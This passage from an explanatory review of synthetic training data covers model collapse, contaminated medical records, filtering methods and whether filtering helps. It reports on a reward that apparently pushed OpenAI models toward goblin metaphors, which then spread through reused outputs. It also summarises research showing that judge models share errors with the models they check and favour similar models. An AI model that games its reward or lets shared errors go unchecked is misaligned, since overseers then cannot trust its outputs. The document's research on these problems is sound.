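The limit of 1.64 depends on the kind of error. In that regression, the errors each round introduces are random, so errors from different rounds partly cancel. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a generator that follows a slightly wrong rule, which is a systematic error. They looked at a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. In the simplest case, when there are many examples, the error is approximately:

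test error ≈ N/n + p²G

Here n is the total number of examples, N reflects the random noise in their labels, p is the synthetic share, and G is the gap between the generator's rule and the true one. The error from random noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second term doesn't depend on n, so if the synthetic share stays constant, the error stops falling at p²G however much data the developer adds. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve this, because with enough data the best weight for them is close to zero.

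Dohmatob and colleagues call this "strong model collapse" and stress that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause it. They are right, but the effect can be very small. The error floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is a ten-thousandth of the floor for purely synthetic data. Their result doesn't contradict that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they use "collapse" for an error that stops falling, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that grows without limit.

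The comparison is also less relevant to a field with few labels. It holds the size of the dataset constant, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer with 100 real examples usually can't get another 900, and has to choose between using the 100 alone and adding 900 synthetic ones. Suppose the 100 real examples alone give an error of 10. With the synthetic examples added, the random part falls to 1 and the systematic part is 0.81 × G. The total is about 5 if G is 5, and about 13 if G is 15, which is worse than using the real examples alone. By this formula, the synthetic data helps only if G is below about 11. The less accurate a model trained on the real data alone, the more flawed the synthetic data can be and still help.

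A test with GPT-2 models on children's stories partially supported the theory. Adding more training text helped less when some of the stories came from another GPT-2 model. Dohmatob and colleagues expect that adding such mixed text will eventually stop helping, but their experiment didn't reach that point. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones until the dataset became very large, and then did worse.

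### When nobody knows which examples are real

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people and models both write to an archive and a developer may not be able to tell their texts apart. In every round, new data arrives, a share α of it comes from the previous model, and the learner fits everything collected so far.

When estimating an average, fitting everything works as long as some of the new data is real, but it can be slow. If at least half of the new data is real, the expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If less than half is real, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(2(1 − α)), where α is the synthetic fraction of the new data. Halving the error requires about four times as many rounds as have already been run if 75% of the new data is synthetic, and twice as many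 if the data is clean. If all the new data is synthetic, the error rises towards the same 1.64 times its starting value, and using only the first batch would be better.

Classification can fail altogether. Suppose a model has to learn the blood pressure above which a guideline recommends treatment. Where the previous model puts patients on the wrong side of that threshold, a share α of the new labels for such patients is wrong. Once α exceeds one half, most of these labels are wrong, as with the systematic errors described earlier. Amin and colleagues prove that repeated fitting can then get stuck at a wrong answer even though real data keeps arriving. They also prove that other algorithms can reach the right answer at any level of contamination below 100%, but the proof ignores how much computation they require, so they are not yet practical.

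### Can one real example prevent collapse?

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* reports that a single data point from outside the loop can prevent collapse, a result published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), supports this, with important conditions.

The proof covers exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. If such a model learns only from its own output, by choosing the settings that make the data most probable, it eventually produces almost no variety. Adding one outside data point can prevent this, even with unlimited synthetic data in each round, but outside data has to be included in every round.

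A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. With m outside points per round, the model's parameters keep fluctuating around the true values instead of settling on them. The formula for the size of these fluctuations has the same form as the one for the uncertainty of an estimate from about 2m real observations. With one outside point per round, the model would therefore be about as reliable as an estimate from two real observations, however many synthetic ones it had seen.

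A prior, a built-in preference for some settings over others, can sometimes replace the outside data. It prevented collapse in one of the example models, but another still collapsed until the researchers added an outside data point. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks operate under very different conditions.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors can grow exponentially without enough real data, and propose having models check their own output when real data is scarce. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a condition under which the bell-curve loop stays stable even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

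### Medical records

Hospitals are a likely place for models to be trained accidentally on earlier models' output. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly a third of US hospitals were already using generative AI in clinical work in 2024. They tested what might happen if models kept learning from records that earlier models had written. The first model trained on real records, and each of the next four trained only on the previous one's output. All five started from the same original model, so the damage had to come from the data.

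The generated text quickly became less varied. On 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the number of different words that GPT-2 used fell from about 12,000 to about 200. A sample of fourth-generation reports did not mention masses, nodules or fractures, though common findings such as pneumonia remained. On a mixed set of 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222.

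Words disappeared much faster than sampling alone can explain. Under the formula from Suresh and colleagues, a word that appears a hundred times in the original reports should almost certainly survive four generations. The models probably overused common phrases, a systematic error, so each later generation learned from text that was already too uniform.

Counting distinct words doesn't always reveal the problem. When Qwen3-8B, a larger and more recent model, went through the same process with 1,000 eye-clinic records, its vocabulary more than tripled. Most of the growth came from irrelevant text, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

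Real inputs didn't prevent the decline either. In another test, a model wrote reports while looking at real X-rays, but learned from reports that the previous generation had written. The share of reports that found nothing seriously wrong when the X-ray showed a dangerous condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the additional errors were omissions. A developer who checks only whether each generated statement has support in its source would miss most of them. (The paper's figures for collapsed lungs contradict each other. Detection falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, while in another the share of X-rays reported as showing the condition rises from 34% to 95%.)

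Two doctors also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They changed 57% of the text in summaries from the model trained on real summaries, and about 88% in those from the last two generations of models. The generator was therefore poor even before models began training on generated text, and a stronger one might decline more slowly.

### More text, real text and filtering

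He and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-2, using 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The table gives the fourth generation's perplexity on real reports:

| Training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real reports only (the first model) | About 5.4 |
| Synthetic reports only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
| 25% real reports, with filtering | 8.1 |
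| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Generating more text failed because the generator had already lost most of its vocabulary. A larger sample shows more precisely what a generator writes, but it can't restore what the generator no longer writes. He and colleagues go further and conclude that more text made the models worse, but the evidence for that is weak because the variation around the 211.5 was about as large as the figure itself.

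Including real reports in the training data, even at 25%, greatly improved the model's ability to predict real reports, but it didn't restore the variety of the model's own writing. With 25% real data, the fourth generation used only 43 different words, compared with 62 for purely synthetic training and several thousand at the start. Perplexity doesn't measure this loss of variety, so a developer who relied on it alone would think the problem was nearly solved.

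The filter was designed to improve variety. It used embeddings from a larger model, GPT-2 Large, to measure how far each synthetic report was from the ten most similar real ones, and kept the closest 75%. But among real reports, it favoured the half furthest from the average, to preserve unusual cases.

With 25% real data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, and the density of medical terms from 49% of its original level to 65%. Perplexity hardly changed. Filtering helped generated X-ray images more, improving their quality by 40% and bringing it close to that achieved with 50% real data and no filtering. He and colleagues conclude that filtering can make limited real data more effective, but that substantial protection required at least 50% to 75% real data.

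This filter selects reports that resemble real ones, whether or not they are accurate. A report that wrongly describes a patient's lungs as clear looks much like thousands of real reports about healthy patients, so it would probably pass. The experiment also changed the selection of real and synthetic reports at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped.

### The goblins

The experiments above created loops deliberately, but a habit can also spread unintentionally, as happened in a commercial setting. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses.

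OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, goblins came up nearly 80 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other.

The instructions for the personality called for playful language but didn't mention creatures. The company therefore examined the reinforcement learning behind it by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

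OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality option, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

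These are all measurements, but how the habit spread is an inference. OpenAI thinks the rewarded style first carried over to ordinary conversations, and that reusing model-written answers as fine-tuning data then reinforced it. The evidence fits this explanation well, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reused answers, which would show how much they contributed. The carry-over from reinforcement learning alone might account for most of the spread.

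OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. Users and employees noticed the habit because the word was so odd, and a simple text search could then find it in the training data. A misread dosage rule that spread the same way would be much harder to notice, and no single word would identify it.

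## How do filters find wrong examples?

A filter selects which generated examples to keep by comparing each one with a reference. The reference can be a rule, the source passage, a second answer to the same question, a judge model's assessment, real training data or an expert's knowledge. A filter tends to miss an error when the reference contains the same error.

### The arithmetic of filtering

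Two numbers describe how well a filter separates right from wrong: the share of right examples that it passes (a) and the share of wrong ones that it passes (b). If a share e of all the generated examples is wrong, then:

share of kept examples that are wrong = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a)

Suppose 20% of 1,000 examples are wrong, and a filter passes 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 760 right examples and 60 wrong ones, so 7.3% of the kept data is wrong. A judge model that misses the same kinds of errors the generator makes might pass 80% of the wrong examples instead. It would then keep 160 of them, and 17.4% of the kept data would be wrong, only slightly less than the 20% before filtering.

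A stricter filter lowers the error rate only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. If 200 of 1,000 examples are wrong, a filter that passes half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones discards 500 examples and leaves the error rate at 20%. In the audit of 60 medical questions described earlier, keeping only the questions that Gemini didn't criticise would have reduced the share of bad ones from 17% to 3%, but it would also have discarded a third of the good ones. That is a good trade when more questions are easy to generate, unless the lost questions are mostly the difficult ones.

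Filtering also changes which errors remain. Suppose half of the 200 wrong examples contain random slips and the other half contain a misconception that the judge shares. If the filter passes 10% of the slips and 90% of the misconceptions, the error rate falls from 20% to 11.6%, but misconceptions now make up 90% of the errors. The filter has mostly removed the random slips, which are less harmful than the misconceptions because the student can average them out.

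### Running code and applying rules

The most reliable filters run or formally verify the generated answer instead of relying on a language model to judge it. A developer can run generated code against tests, run a database query and inspect the result, or use a proof checker to verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. But code can pass its tests and still solve the wrong problem, especially if the generator misread the question and also wrote the tests. Likewise, a proof checker can't detect that a correctly proved formal statement differs from what the question asked.

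Most specialised knowledge cannot be checked by running code. If an example calculates that a 12-kilogram child needs 180 mg of a drug at 15 mg per kilogram, a program can confirm the multiplication but not that 15 mg per kilogram is the correct dose.

Simple rules can also save money by stopping a bad example before the generator finishes it. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, call their version of this MSIFR, for multi-stage in-flight rejection. It generates maths and science problems with solutions, and applies rules at three points:

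- **Before the solution.** It rejects a problem that has no question mark, contains non-English script, or is shorter than 8 words or longer than 100.
- **Halfway through the solution.** It looks for arithmetic errors, phrases typical of hallucination, and numbers more than 100 times as large as any in the problem.
- **At the end.** It rejects a solution that breaks off or whose final answer doesn't match its working.

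Examples that pass the early checks go on to a judge model and a check for duplicates. The paper reports that MSIFR used 11% to 77% fewer tokens than generating everything in full, although its results include reductions as small as 1%. In a test on 1,000 samples from each of seven datasets, the early checks rejected an average of 3.2% of the good examples and let through 8.7% of the bad ones. "Good" means that an example passed the system's own final checks, so an example with an error that every check misses would count as good.

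In the paper's worked example, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, four times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third, for a total of 468. The model calculates the second month as 3 × 60 = 180, and MSIFR stops it after 254 tokens instead of 875. The model misread "four times" but multiplied correctly, although the paper calls the error an arithmetic inconsistency. None of the rules the paper lists would obviously catch such a misreading.

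### Checking against the source passage

With grounded generation, a developer can split each example into claims and have a model test whether the source supports them, as in the audits described earlier. For a question-answer pair, the model first has to combine the question and answer into a statement. The faulty example about colorectal cancer becomes "The 95% confidence range of the mutation analysis was 87.1–99.9%", which the abstract doesn't support.

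Judge models seem to assess facts better when they can see the original text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 web texts. A model continued each text from its opening, and three judge models looked for false statements in the continuation, with and without the original continuation for comparison. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o found definite falsehoods in 43% of the model's continuations without the original and 62.5% with it. Without a reference, another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reported definite falsehoods in 21% to 53% of the human-written originals, depending on the instructions. Some web pages do contain errors, but the highest figure is probably an overestimate.

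The researchers reported how often judges flagged texts, not how often the judges were right, so the conclusion that judges did better with the original rests partly on the researchers' own reading of the verdicts. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Even when GPT-4o could see the original, it flagged between 44% and 94% of the same continuations as definitely false, depending on how tolerant the instructions were. A developer needs to test the instructions as well as the judge.

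As with the audits, this kind of check misses errors in the source itself, and finding omissions takes a separate check.

### Answering the question again

A round-trip check tests whether a question and its answer belong together. Alberti and colleagues used three models in four steps, illustrated here with their example, a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series in 1903:

1. The first model picks a short answer from the passage: "1903".
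2. The second model sees the passage and the answer, and writes a question: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. The third model sees the passage and the question but not the answer, and answers "1903".
4. The two answers match, so the developer keeps the example.

This process kept 2.4 million examples from 8 million passages when the models were trained on one question dataset, and 3.2 million when they were trained on another. In a sample the researchers read, 39% of 46 kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. Together with the numbers kept, these rates suggest that the filter passed over half of the correct examples and a quarter to a third of the wrong ones. Most of the kept data was still wrong, but today's generators make far fewer errors, so the same filter would leave far cleaner data.

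The correct examples that a filter discards are a more lasting problem. Puri and colleagues found that round-trip checks rejected questions that had good answers. They generated two questions per answer and checked each separately, so they lost an answer only if both questions failed. Shakeri and colleagues point out that some good examples fail because they are hard for the model doing the checking. In a specialised field, those may be the most useful examples for training the student model.

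*End-to-End QA on COVID-19* describes a looser test that doesn't require the answers to match. A reading model scores every possible answer in the passage, and the filter uses the highest score as a measure of whether the question is answerable, dropping questions that score below a threshold. The paper sets the threshold using labelled questions about the coronavirus, and a developer in a new field may not have labelled questions for that field.

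For search queries, the equivalent check is whether a query finds the document it came from. *Promptagator* (2022) first trains a search model on all the generated pairs of queries and documents. It then runs each query through that model and keeps the pair only if the document is among the top results. The search model is trained on the same faulty pairs it is supposed to filter out, but this can still work because random mismatches between queries and documents largely cancel out in training. If the generator consistently misinterprets a term, however, the search model learns the same error and the filter keeps the pairs that contain it.

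The same model can also both write the examples and check them. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new passages, questions and answers in the style of three small datasets. To check the answers, they had GPT-4 answer the questions again from the passages. Because GPT-4 also wrote the passages, a false statement in one of them would pass this check as long as GPT-4 gave the same answer both times.

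When the prompts contained one real example, filtering raised the student's exact-match score from 30.8% to 31.9% on CovidQA, which covers coronavirus research, but lowered it from 32.2% to 30.8% on PolicyQA, which covers privacy policies. On TechQA, a technical-support dataset, every score was a multiple of 11.1%, which suggests that the test had only about nine questions, too few to show whether filtering helped.

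### Taking a vote

Another approach is to ask the generator the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or to keep the question only when most of the answers agree. This removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next but not ones that the generator always makes. It can also make matters worse when the generator's most likely answer is wrong, because taking more votes makes that answer more certain to win.

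Suppose a generator answers one yes/no question wrongly 40% of the time and another wrongly 60% of the time. If a filter keeps the majority answer from five votes, the chance of keeping a wrong answer is 32% for the first question and 68% for the second. With 51 votes, the chances are 7% and 93%. The votes on both questions split about 60 to 40, so the split doesn't show which question is which.

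Near-unanimous votes aren't a reliable sign of correctness either. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from several OpenAI models. On a set of very hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, but 28% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong.

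Current models answer most of these questions correctly, so the 48% doesn't apply to them. The result matters for questions that are hard for the generator, as specialised questions often are. Part of the agreement came from a bias toward options in certain positions, so developers who use voting on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options each time.

Shakeri and colleagues' filter keeps the answers that the generator gave the highest probability. This is similar to voting but needs no extra model calls. It has the same weakness as voting, since a generator can assign a high probability to a mistake.

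Votes from different models should be more informative than repeated votes from one model, but different models can make the same mistakes. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model scores an example or gives a verdict on it. It is the most flexible filter, because a developer can prompt it to assess accuracy, clarity, safety or anything else. Without a source or a reference answer, though, it can check the example only against what it learned in training.

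Small models may hardly work as judges without special training. Tan and colleagues had a large model spoil the continuations of ordinary texts, then asked judges to choose between the original and the spoiled version. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing, choosing correctly 45% to 56% of the time depending on the type of text. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 66% to 85%. The judges tended to choose text that felt complete over text that made sense in context. Training the small model on such pairs raised its score above 90%.

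A filter's errors also depend on the score at which the judge accepts an example. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models to estimate the chance that their own maths solutions were right. These models were much better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. Requiring more confidence caught more of the wrong solutions, which lowered b, but eventually discarded many right ones, which lowered a.

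### When the judge makes the generator's mistakes

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. Pairs of more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Whatever the cause, a model used as a filter will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the generator.

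*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong answer. The official answers to a few of these questions may be wrong, but a panel of model judges would not help catch wrong answers to the others.

Shared errors can also lead a judge model to rate the weaker generator higher. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judge models marked answers from many other models without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to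 the judge averaged 0.84. The correlation was weaker, but still present, after controlling for the models' real accuracy. Goel and colleagues too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much this matters. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, then:

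chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both models get exactly the same questions wrong.

To apply this to filtering, suppose a generator answers yes/no questions and gets 20% wrong. A judge answers the same questions, and the developer keeps an example when the two agree. The formula gives these results:

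| Judge's error rate | Correlation of errors | Kept examples that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 5.9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 10.5% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 14.3% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 6.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 for models' written verdicts on simple true/false claims. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, the correlation would have to be 0.75 for the judge to pass 80% of the generator's errors. The 17.4% figure is therefore pessimistic as an average, though it could be realistic for a topic that both models misunderstand.

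The last row of the table shows that halving the judge's error rate helps about as much as removing the correlation altogether. This fits what Gorbett and colleagues found when they compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had a lower correlation (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% instead of 9.8%). With another method, that share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% instead of 8.4%). A developer choosing a judge should therefore give accuracy in the field priority over a different model family.

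They also catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in writing. In the remaining cases, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so a check for contradictions can't find the error.

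Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is essentially the judgement that a filter makes when it checks a claim against a source. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

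Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this task and better on two similar ones.

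Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many statements that divided them. Some of the judges' errors are therefore defensible readings, and agreement among the judges is probably better evidence that they are right when the claims are clear-cut.

### Comparing with real training data

A filter can also ask whether an example would push the student in the same direction as real data. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, do this while the student is training, with a method called FROST. For every example, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how the example would change the model's weights. FROST keeps a running average of the gradients from real examples and scores each synthetic example by its agreement with that average:

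score = average real gradient · synthetic example's gradient

The dot product multiplies matching numbers in the two gradients and adds the results. If the real data gives the gradient (2, −1) for two weights, a synthetic example with the gradient (1, −1) scores 3, and one with (−1, 1) scores −3. A positive score means that a small training step on the example should also reduce the student's error on real data. FROST calculates the score for only part of the model to save computing time.

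Scores for individual examples are noisy, so FROST first checks the average score of a whole batch. If that average is moderate compared with recent batches, FROST keeps the entire batch. Otherwise, it examines the examples one by one. In the language-model test, it dropped the lowest-scoring quarter and any examples with unusually high scores. The researchers exclude very high scores because, in an image test, training on high-scoring batches improved the student quickly at first but then gave unsteady results.

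In the language-model test, a small Qwen model turned questions into database queries. Trained on 8,659 human-written examples, it got 57.1% of the queries right. Adding 34,636 synthetic examples raised this to 64.8%. Using FROST to drop 20.4% of the synthetic data raised it further to 65.7%, compared with 64.1% when the same amount was dropped at random.

A larger test used a commercial system that predicts whether people will respond to adverts. The synthetic examples linked real purchases to adverts by guesswork, and adding all of them made the system's predictions 0.211% worse than training on real data alone. When FROST dropped 36% of the synthetic examples, adding the rest made predictions 0.096% better than that baseline. Earlier work on such systems treated an improvement of 0.02% as significant, according to the researchers.

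FROST doesn't need a judge model, so it avoids the problem of shared knowledge, but it measures usefulness rather than truth. A wrong dosage in the right format could still score well while the student is mainly learning the format. A correct example about a rare disease could score badly if no real example resembles it. The method also needs enough real data for a stable average, and a hundred labelled examples may not be enough.

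### Expert review

Experts can find errors that every model shares, but they are slow and expensive. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage review of 1,084 test questions. A legal assistant checked each question for clarity and relevance, a specialist checked the law, and the two then decided together whether to approve it. They rejected only 42 questions but edited 93% of the ones they approved, even though law students and the project's own legal team had written the questions.

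Three specialists covered ten areas of law, and in most areas only one of them reviewed the questions. No second expert independently checked the same questions, so it is unknown how often a specialist's own mistakes survived. Specialist review also becomes impractical with hundreds of thousands of generated examples.

An expert can estimate how well an automatic filter works in a few hours by reading some of the examples it kept and some that it discarded. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the data, and the expert finds errors in 8 of 100 kept examples and 60 of 100 discarded ones. Then about 18% of the original data was wrong, and the filter passes about 90% of the right examples and 35% of the wrong ones. Comparing the 8 missed errors can also show whether they are unrelated mistakes or come from one misconception that the filter shares with the generator.

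## Does filtering make the trained model better?

Filtering makes a dataset cleaner but also smaller, and it often removes hard or unusual examples along with the incorrect ones. The student improves only if removing the errors helps more than losing the other examples hurts. The fairest test compares the filtered dataset with a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered data, but many experiments omit it.

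### Where filtering helped

Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-GDA*, did include it. They adapted DeBERTa, a small model, to check whether a claim follows from a set of retrieved documents. A language model wrote some claims that the documents supported and some that they didn't, and other tools reworded or shortened these for variety. AlignScore, an existing checking model, acted as a weak teacher by estimating how likely each claim was to be supported. The filter then gave each claim a penalty and kept those with the lowest:

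penalty = (distance from the nearest real claim)² + λ₁ × doubt about the label − λ₂ × DeBERTa's error on the claim

It therefore favoured claims that looked real, had labels that matched the teacher's, and were hard for the student. The scores below, averaged over four datasets, give the chance that the model ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| DeBERTa's training data | Score |
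|---|---|
| No further training | 0.708 |
| Generated claims | 0.858 |
| Generated and reworded claims, chosen at random | 0.835 |
| Generated and reworded claims, filtered | 0.878 |
| Human-labelled claims | 0.885 |

AlignScore scored 0.837, and the student trained on filtered claims beat it on three of the four datasets. The student could do better than AlignScore because it learned mostly from claims on which AlignScore and the generator agreed. Each claim was labeled according to whether the generator had been told to write a supported or an unsupported one, and the filter tended to drop claims when AlignScore disagreed with the label.

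Filtering added 0.043 compared with choosing at random from the same pool, but only 0.020 compared with skipping the rewording. Most of the improvement came from having generated data at all. The researchers also tuned the filter on a small set of human-labelled examples, though they report that 30 were enough.

People can also check the data. Maufe, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2022), in *A Pipeline for Generating, Annotating and Employing Synthetic Data*, had crowdworkers label 1,117 model-written question-answer pairs. Fine-tuning on these pairs raised F1 on question answering in the target domain by 8.75 points. That is a large gain from a small dataset, but it appears to be measured against models without this training, so it combines the effects of generation and labelling. The same pairs might have helped without the crowdworkers.

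The amount of data affects how much filtering matters. In *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR*, Ugan and Waibel (2026) trained Whisper, an open speech-recognition model, to handle German sentences containing English words. GPT-4o wrote the sentences and a speech synthesiser read them aloud, sometimes adding sounds that weren't in the text. A smaller Whisper model transcribed each recording, and the filter dropped recordings whose transcripts differed too much from the text.

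Before training, Whisper's error rate on the English words was 26.59%. The best result, 17.85%, came from 1,000 recordings and the strictest filter, which allowed mismatches in up to 5% of characters. With a 40% limit, 1,000 recordings gave 23.60%, no better than without a filter. Even 246,503 recordings gave 20.84% at that limit. Filtering mattered less as the dataset grew, as one would expect if the synthesiser's errors were mostly random.

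Those results came from a training method that discourages large changes to the model. With ordinary LoRA, the error rate was above 43% at every dataset size, so the training method mattered more than the filter. Even with the better method, training on 1,000 loosely filtered recordings raised the error rate on ordinary German from 8.53% to 11.59%.

### Where filtering made little difference

In an experiment on computer code, training on a much cleaner dataset hardly improved the student model. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation*, had DeepSeek-R1 write unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. They kept a test file only if it ran, more than 30% of its tests passed, and it executed more than 30% of the lines in the code being tested.

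Filtering cut the dataset from 74,518 examples to 45,598 and raised the average pass rate within it from 56.6% to 87.6%. But the student's own tests passed 34.2% of the time after training on the filtered data and 36.2% after training on everything, a difference well within what chance could produce. Only one of five measures improved significantly, the share of planted bugs that the tests caught, which rose from 88.7% to 96.9%.

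Hua and colleagues note that the filter reduced the variety of the data as well as its size. They didn't train a student on a random sample of 45,598 examples, so the benefit of cleaner data may have been cancelled out by the loss of data. Repairing the examples looked more promising than deleting them. The student's pass rate was 31.6% when it trained on DeepSeek-R1's first drafts and 36.2% when it trained on drafts that DeepSeek-R1 had up to five rounds to fix. In the experiments on misalignment, correcting bad medical advice also worked better than deleting it.

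Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, did control for size. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers, and for each filter the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. These are the results for answers to maths questions (percent correct):

| Answers used for training | Maths tests | Maths, code and science tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
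| Random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| English-only answers | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Answers approved by a GPT judge | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Answers without long paragraphs | 64.5 | 38.0 |

On maths, no filter beat keeping a random half of the answers. The judge's selection scored 3.4 points lower than the random half, a gap that the uncertainty of about 1 point in each score would not easily explain. On code and science, some filters beat random selection, but none clearly beat keeping every answer. Guha and colleagues therefore did not filter answers for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

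Filtering the questions was more useful. Keeping the hardest questions, or those that drew the longest answers, improved results by about 4% to 6% over choosing at random. The judge may have done harm by being more likely to reject long answers to hard questions, but this is a guess. Choosing hard questions doesn't always help, either. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which describes a model that reasons about images and text, reports that filtering by difficulty and filtering by length both lowered performance. Its developers attribute this to the loss of variety and kept all 583,000 examples.

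### Wrong solutions can still teach reasoning

Answer filters do little for maths partly because wrong solutions are surprisingly good training data. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. A program checked the final answers and found 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. The researchers then trained one copy of each student model on only the right solutions and another on only the wrong ones.

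The students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as the others on maths tests and kept 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained models. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 34.6% of the problems it had trained on, up from 13.1%, although every solution in its training data was wrong.

A solution with 30 steps and one arithmetic slip contains 29 sound steps, and the student learns from all of them through next-word prediction. The slips also vary from one solution to the next, so they tend to average out. The student doesn't need to remember the final answer, because each new problem will have a different one. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches the student a way of working that uses knowledge it already has. The wrong solutions may also have helped because they come more often from hard problems, which may be more instructive.

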